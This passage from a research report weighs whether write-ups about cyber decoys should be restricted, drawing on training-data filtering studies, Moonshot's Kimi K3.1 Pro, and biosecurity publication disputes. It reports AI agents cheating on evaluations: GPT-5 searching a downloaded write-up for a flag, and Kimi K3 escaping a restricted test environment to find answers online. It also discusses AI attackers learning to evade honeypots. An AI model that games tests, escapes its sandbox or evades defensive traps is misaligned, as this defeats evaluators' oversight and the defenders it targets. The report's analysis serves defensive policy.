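A developer can remove chosen material from a training corpus wherever it appears, including copies and summaries the defender has never seen. This is the strongest of the four methods for keeping knowledge out of a model, but defenders have the least control over it.

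O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several models of the same design from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, the researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data. They used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter had two steps. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and let the rest, more than 90 per cent, through without further checks. A small language model then checked the flagged documents and removed those it classified as being about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, between 8 and 9.5 per cent of the total.

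The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers one at a time, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still showed substantial resistance when the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

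O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many for someone who already has the computers and skill to fine-tune a model. They think finding good training text may be harder. For decoys, that text would be easier to find, because defenders have already published much of what an attacker would need.

A filter for decoys could work in a similar way. Words such as "honeytoken" are distinctive enough for the first step, and the second step could separate computer traps from other uses of "honeypot". But other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, filtering could keep a honeypot's fingerprint out of a model's knowledge, but it would not prevent a general suspicion of convenient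 finds.

They also tried adding false information, as a defender might by flooding the web with misleading write-ups. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed these versions into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the real subject. The researchers think the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess some answers. False write-ups about decoys could similarly teach a model that decoys are worth looking for. Tracebit's false list of decoys worked much better, but its agents read the list during the attack rather than in training.

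### Filtering parts of a document

Many pages mention decoys only in passing, such as a long guide to cloud security with one paragraph on fake keys. A filter that removes whole documents must either remove the whole guide or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a more precise method that removes only the relevant words.

Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while preserving related knowledge such as biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After they removed the medical words from its training text, it predicted medical text so poorly that a model trained on unfiltered text could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, with about one-thirtieth of the computing power needed to match it. Both methods worked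 better on larger models. The filtered model did about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little in other subjects, though it became slightly worse at biology.

Medical knowledge was also harder to add to a model that had never seen the medical words. That model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as one that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading "unlearning" method.

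These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a subject out of a model, but a filter would probably make more mistakes with writing about decoys than with medicine. Medicine is a huge subject with its own vocabulary, whereas writing about decoys shares most of its words with the rest of computer security.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reported a similar comparison on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse.

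*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. Moonshot gave the model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts at each task to use the flaw to run its own code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
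| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The effect may have been modest partly because Moonshot filtered late. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training, so it kept what K3 had learned in pretraining. According to Maier, Moonshot removed security material from a middle stage of training and security tasks from the later trial-and-error stage, but kept general programming tasks. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary programming skill, which no filter for security text would remove.

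The test did not measure whether the model could recognise decoys. A particular honeypot's fingerprint is more like the biological facts in *Deep Ignorance* than programming skill, so filtering might have more effect on it. Moonshot would still have to remove the fingerprint from the original pretraining text, and Maier's account does not mention decoys among the material Moonshot removed.

### Other models and live search

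A filter affects only the models of the developer who uses it. An attacker using ARTEX, for example, can switch to a model whose developer did not filter. DeepSeek's open model already beat the released version of Kimi on Moonshot's own test. Developers also choose different things to remove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and explicit content, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering harmful material but give no precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. A defender would therefore have trouble finding out whether a filter covered a given write-up.

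Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using text it reads while it works. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. An attacking agent could likewise use a write-up from its prompt or a web search.

Agents often look up material about their own tasks during tests. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its records of agents attempting 40 hacking challenges from old contests. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of an online write-up, and one in which the older o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a write-up and searched it for the letters that the secret answer would start with. CAISI found no such successes among the other models it checked, most of which were older or less capable.

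Later reports suggest that this behaviour is now common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists searching the internet for solutions among the frequent forms of cheating. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to find a test's answers online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that agents could retrieve from the web the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one medical test.

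These agents had a strong reason to search, because they were solving puzzles that plainly had answers. An intruder's agent that finds a key may have no sign that anyone has written about it, but if it does search, a filter will not stop it. Testers can cut an agent off from the internet, as *Search-Time Contamination* recommends, but a defender usually cannot, because the agent runs on the attacker's computer. A robots.txt file will not stop the agent either if it downloads the page with an ordinary command, as GPT-5 did.

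Developers can train a model not to use certain information even when it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped models from answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the passage overcame every defence they tried. Circuit breaking would also be a poor choice for decoys, because a defender's assistant could not use a write-up the defender gave it.

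### What filtering would cost defenders

Defenders use language models too. In the Gingerbread House, for example, a language model plans the decoys for each application, and a model that has never read about decoys might be worse at designing them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more broadly that defenders need AI agents with offensive skills, and notes that good data for teaching those skills is already hard to get. Moonshot also argued that open access to capable models helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

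In the closest test of what a filtered model would lose, Rathi and Radford checked whether models trained without medical text could still recognise it. The models were almost as good as ordinary ones at telling medical words from other words, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They had much more trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained without write-ups on decoys might recognise that a question is about deception, but struggle to say whether a fake database would fool an intruder better than a fake key.

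A defender can make up for some of this by putting the missing text in the prompt, just as an attacker can. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. For decoys, this would combine filtering with vetted access, so that a defender's assistant could read the material when needed but an attacker's agent could neither recall it nor find it online.

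The arrangement would work only for material that had never been public. Reading a text also does not always help a model as much as training on it. GPT-4o became only slightly better at spotting the traps when given excerpts of the CHeaT paper, but far better after fine-tuning. A defender's model might similarly struggle to turn a document it has only read into a convincing decoy.

A broad filter could even hurt defenders more than attackers, because a company's security team may have to use approved models, while an intruder can use any model. A narrower filter that removed only fingerprints would hurt defenders less, since a defender who needs to check a honeypot for fingerprints can give the model a list. Filtering also seems to work well on precise facts like fingerprints.

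## What restricted publication has achieved in biology

Biologists have argued for decades about whether to publish work that could help someone make a weapon. They have delayed papers, removed details and released data only to approved people. A defender with a sensitive write-up about decoys has much the same options. Most of the disputes in biology were about dangerous findings, but the closest parallel to decoys is a 2025 paper about a defence, the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA.

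### Four disputes about dangerous findings

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack using botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, on the US milk supply and estimated that it could poison hundreds of thousands of people. Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* quotes a health department official who called the paper a "road map for terrorists". McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* reports that the journal, PNAS, held the paper for four weeks at the department's request and then published it as originally accepted. The delay did not keep the idea secret, because Wein described it in the *New York Times* in May, a month before the paper came out.

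The dairy industry thought that PNAS should have held the paper back. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association writes that the industry had been working on this threat with the government since 2002. Detlefsen rejects the argument that terrorists already knew everything in the paper, because other people might copy an idea from the news. More than 500 newspapers ran the story.

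Detlefsen's account also shows how secrecy can do harm. Government scientists found in the 1950s that pasteurisation destroyed nearly all of the toxin in milk, and more recent tests had similar results. Neither set of results was public, so Wein relied on tests with foods such as tomato soup and canned corn, which suggested that the toxin was much harder to destroy. The published estimate may have been too alarming partly because the better evidence was secret. Wein also told Stanford GSB (2005) that changes to pasteurisation since 2001 might mean a lower toll, but he still wanted every milk tanker tested for the toxin, at a cost of about one cent per half-gallon.

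The dispute over H5N1 bird flu involved a far greater danger. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans.

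The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members have security clearance. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The board could not enforce its advice, but the journals agreed to follow it, *Science* on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them.

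In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and reversed its advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the vote for full publication was unanimous on one paper and 12 to 6 on the other. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Another reason, according to board member Ken Berns, was that there was no good international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on" (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

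Some scientists took this as proof that restriction cannot work. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential report on such research, told Holtcamp that mandatory controls will fail because the field is worldwide and the United States can classify only its own research. The microbiologist Richard Ebright concluded instead that scientists will not regulate themselves and that nobody should have done the experiments. US policy moved some way towards Ebright's view. From March 2012, funding agencies had to look for such risks when scientists first proposed the work, because a manuscript is almost impossible to control once it exists.

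In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health described what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin, from a baby with botulism. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. Unlike the restriction proposed for H5N1, this one was meant to end once there was a treatment. Other scientists later showed that one of the existing antitoxins did work, and the sequence became public. The danger turned out to be smaller than it had seemed, but withholding the sequence probably made it harder for other laboratories to discover that.

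The team that rebuilt horsepox published its method. Led by David Evans at the University of Alberta, the team made the virus, a relative of smallpox that is not known to threaten people, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after a journal committee decided that the benefits, including a possible new vaccine, outweighed the risks. Critics replied that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Defenders said that specialists already knew such a synthesis was possible, and news of the team's success had been public since 2017.

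No known attack has been based on any of these papers. That is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because very few people attempt biological attacks, and there would probably also have been none if the journals had withheld everything.

### A write-up of a defence

Evans's team bought its DNA the way many other laboratories do. Companies that make DNA usually check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. More than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which develops shared rules for these checks.

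In 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft investigated whether AI tools for designing proteins could get past DNA screening software. These tools can rewrite a protein's sequence with the aim of preserving its shape, and therefore perhaps its function, which Microsoft compares to paraphrasing a sentence. Screening software mostly checks for similarity to known sequences, so it may miss a rewritten one. In a first test, up to 100 per cent of rewritten versions of the poison ricin got past the software at two large suppliers, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

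Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They generated 76,080 variants of 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and sent them to four developers of screening software. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the original proteins. Its performance on the variants differed widely, and one tool missed more than 75 per cent of the potential toxins. After the developers updated their software, about 3 per cent of the potentially dangerous variants still got through, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

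The team followed coordinated disclosure, keeping the problem secret while it worked on a fix. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a White House biosecurity official who had read the first paper advised against distributing it. In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann says that the major screening systems had a fix for the first examples within a week or two. The team then spent months testing whether the fix worked on other proteins, and told the consortium's members about it around July 2024. But Wittmann says that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years.

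The delay was so long partly because the experts disagreed. Some told the team never to share such information, and others said nobody could build defences without it. The team withheld the most sensitive details from the manuscript, but the journal's reviewers asked for some of them. The team resolved this by giving the data and software to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that decides who may have them.

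Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, says in the podcast that the team sorted the material by how much it would add to what an attacker could already do with public tools. The team put the rewritten sequences in one tier because they would save an attacker some work. The next tier also includes whether the screening software caught each sequence, which would save much more work. The last tier contains the computer code for the whole process.

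Applicants must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Alexanian says most people with a recognised institution and a reason should get access, and that anyone IBBIS turns down will receive the reasons and can challenge them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that IBBIS can release material when the risk has passed, and that Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally approved tiered access to hazardous information.

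IBBIS can keep the material from people who want a shortcut but cannot stop an expert from repeating the work, because the design tools are open source. The team accepted this limit. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* quotes Jacob Beal, who develops screening software, as saying that there is "no point in trying to erect a door" behind someone already in the room.

The danger may also have been smaller than the first results suggested, because the team worked entirely on computers and did not know whether the rewritten proteins would function. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a laboratory with harmless proteins and found that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it escaped detection and still worked.

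In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported that the repaired software also coped with another way of disguising orders, although two of the four tools needed upgrades. They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. IBBIS controls access to the data from this study too. Restricting the original data evidently did not prevent follow-up research, but many of the same people worked on both studies, so this does not show how easily an outsider could have done it.

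The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall welcomed the 2025 study but asked in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) which weaknesses remained unknown. A repair also protects only the companies that use it. Screening is voluntary, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own equipment instead of ordering it.

### Rules and proposals in 2025 and 2026

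Governments have mostly tried to control orders for DNA instead of papers about it. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening these orders. A 2024 US framework would let government-funded researchers buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders, but by October 2025 the government was rewriting it. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, notes that an executive order in May 2025 also addressed screening. The US government's 2024 policy on risky pathogen research covered only government-funded work, as Epstein points out, and extending it to private research would have required new regulations or a new law.

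Newer proposals focus on the data that AI models learn from. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reviewing what the set includes. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels rank data by how much each type would help a model gain dangerous abilities, and each level has its own technical restrictions. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the idea to the rules for sensitive health records and reports that most biological data would stay open.

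The scheme covers new data, so it does not depend on withdrawing what is already public. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet. Controlling access to it could therefore make a difference, whereas trying to remove existing information about infectious diseases from the internet would probably be futile and could harm useful research.

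Other proposals would build the systems that the NSABB lacked in 2012. In a memo published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) argues for federal controls on access to biological data. Judd reasons that controls would allow more data to be shared, because government collections would be too risky to combine without them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* would apply similar tiers of access to AI tools. Some scientific publishers already do something similar. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes how Dryad, a public data archive, can turn down a risky submission and refer the researchers to an archive with tighter access.

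These are mostly proposals, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. An epidemic would be a hard test, because scientists would urgently need data on the new pathogen just when the case for restricting it was strongest. The evidence that leaving data out of training can keep a model from learning a subject comes mainly from experiments such as *Deep Ignorance*.

### How well the comparison fits

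The table compares the two biological cases that tested restriction most thoroughly with decoys.

| | H5N1 papers | DNA screening paper | Write-ups about decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hazardous | The finding itself | Knowing what gets past a defence | Knowing how to recognise or avoid a defence |
| How long the hazard lasts | Possibly decades | Until suppliers install software that catches the variants | Hours or days for the position of a honeytoken that its owner can move; years for the fingerprint of a neglected honeypot |
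| Whether a repair exists | Vaccines and drugs, which take time to develop and supply | A software update, first ready within two weeks | A new decoy or an updated honeypot; often none for a trap that models have learned to resist |
| Who needs the details | Flu researchers and health officials in many countries | A small number of specialists | Potentially any organisation that builds or runs decoys |
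| Who can vet them | No agency was willing | IBBIS | No single body; vendors and industry groups for some users |

A write-up about decoys is much more like the screening paper than the H5N1 papers. It does not give an intruder a way in, just as knowing how to avoid screening does not give anyone the skill to make a weapon. The possible harm is also far smaller than a pandemic. Losing one kind of alarm usually can't justify an endowed institution and a two-year delay the way a small risk of catastrophe can.

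Restriction is also easier in biology because there are few attackers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, told Michigan Public that his company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He contrasted this with cybersecurity, where many people are constantly trying to break in. A biological secret may last for years because hardly anyone is looking for it. Alexanian adds that a biological design is harmless until someone physically makes it, which gives suppliers a chance to stop them. An AI attacker, by contrast, can immediately use what it reads about a decoy.

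The largest difference from biology may be the number of people who need the information. IFP, a think tank, counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA orders. A committee can assess a group of that size, and most DNA suppliers need only the updated software, not the data behind it. Decoys have far more users, many of them small companies without a security specialist. An application that asks for an institution and a research purpose would exclude some of these users. It would not reliably exclude intruders, because criminals can set up a company and penetration testers have good reasons to study the same material.

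Some defenders could still release a repair separately from its explanation, as the screening team did. A honeypot vendor can send its customers a version that removes a known fingerprint and tell only a few researchers what the fingerprint was. This would not work for freely copied texts or for traps that depend on a weakness in language models, because no such update exists for them.

Sorting material by how much it adds to public knowledge also works for decoys. A team with a collection like the CHeaT items could publish the techniques and average results, and share the complete set only on request. It could restrict the results for each item and model more tightly, because they would help an attacker choose a model that resists the traps.

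The team would need to arrange access to the withheld details before withholding anything. The NSABB recommended redaction before finding that nobody would distribute the details, whereas the screening team had IBBIS ready to handle access when its paper came out. The team would also need to decide what to withhold before giving talks or posting drafts. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that Fouchier had announced his result at a conference before the board reviewed the paper. Deciding early matters even more for decoys, because a draft posted before the decision may already be in a training corpus.

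Scientists who oppose restriction also object that it hides mistakes. A former president of the American Society for Microbiology warned in 2002 that censorship would provide "a false sense of protection". The milk and toxin cases support part of this warning, because secrecy probably made the danger harder to judge in both. People overestimated a threat in those cases, but with decoys they are more likely to overestimate a defence. A company may keep relying on a trap that no longer works if only approved researchers can see the test results that show it failing.

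A long delay before publication would also make a write-up about decoys less useful. The screening team could spend nearly two years deciding what to publish because suppliers already had the fix and the proteins were not changing. AI attackers change much faster. The success rates reported for Mantis in 2024 were out of date within two years, so a similar delay could leave defenders with instructions for trapping models that few attackers still used.
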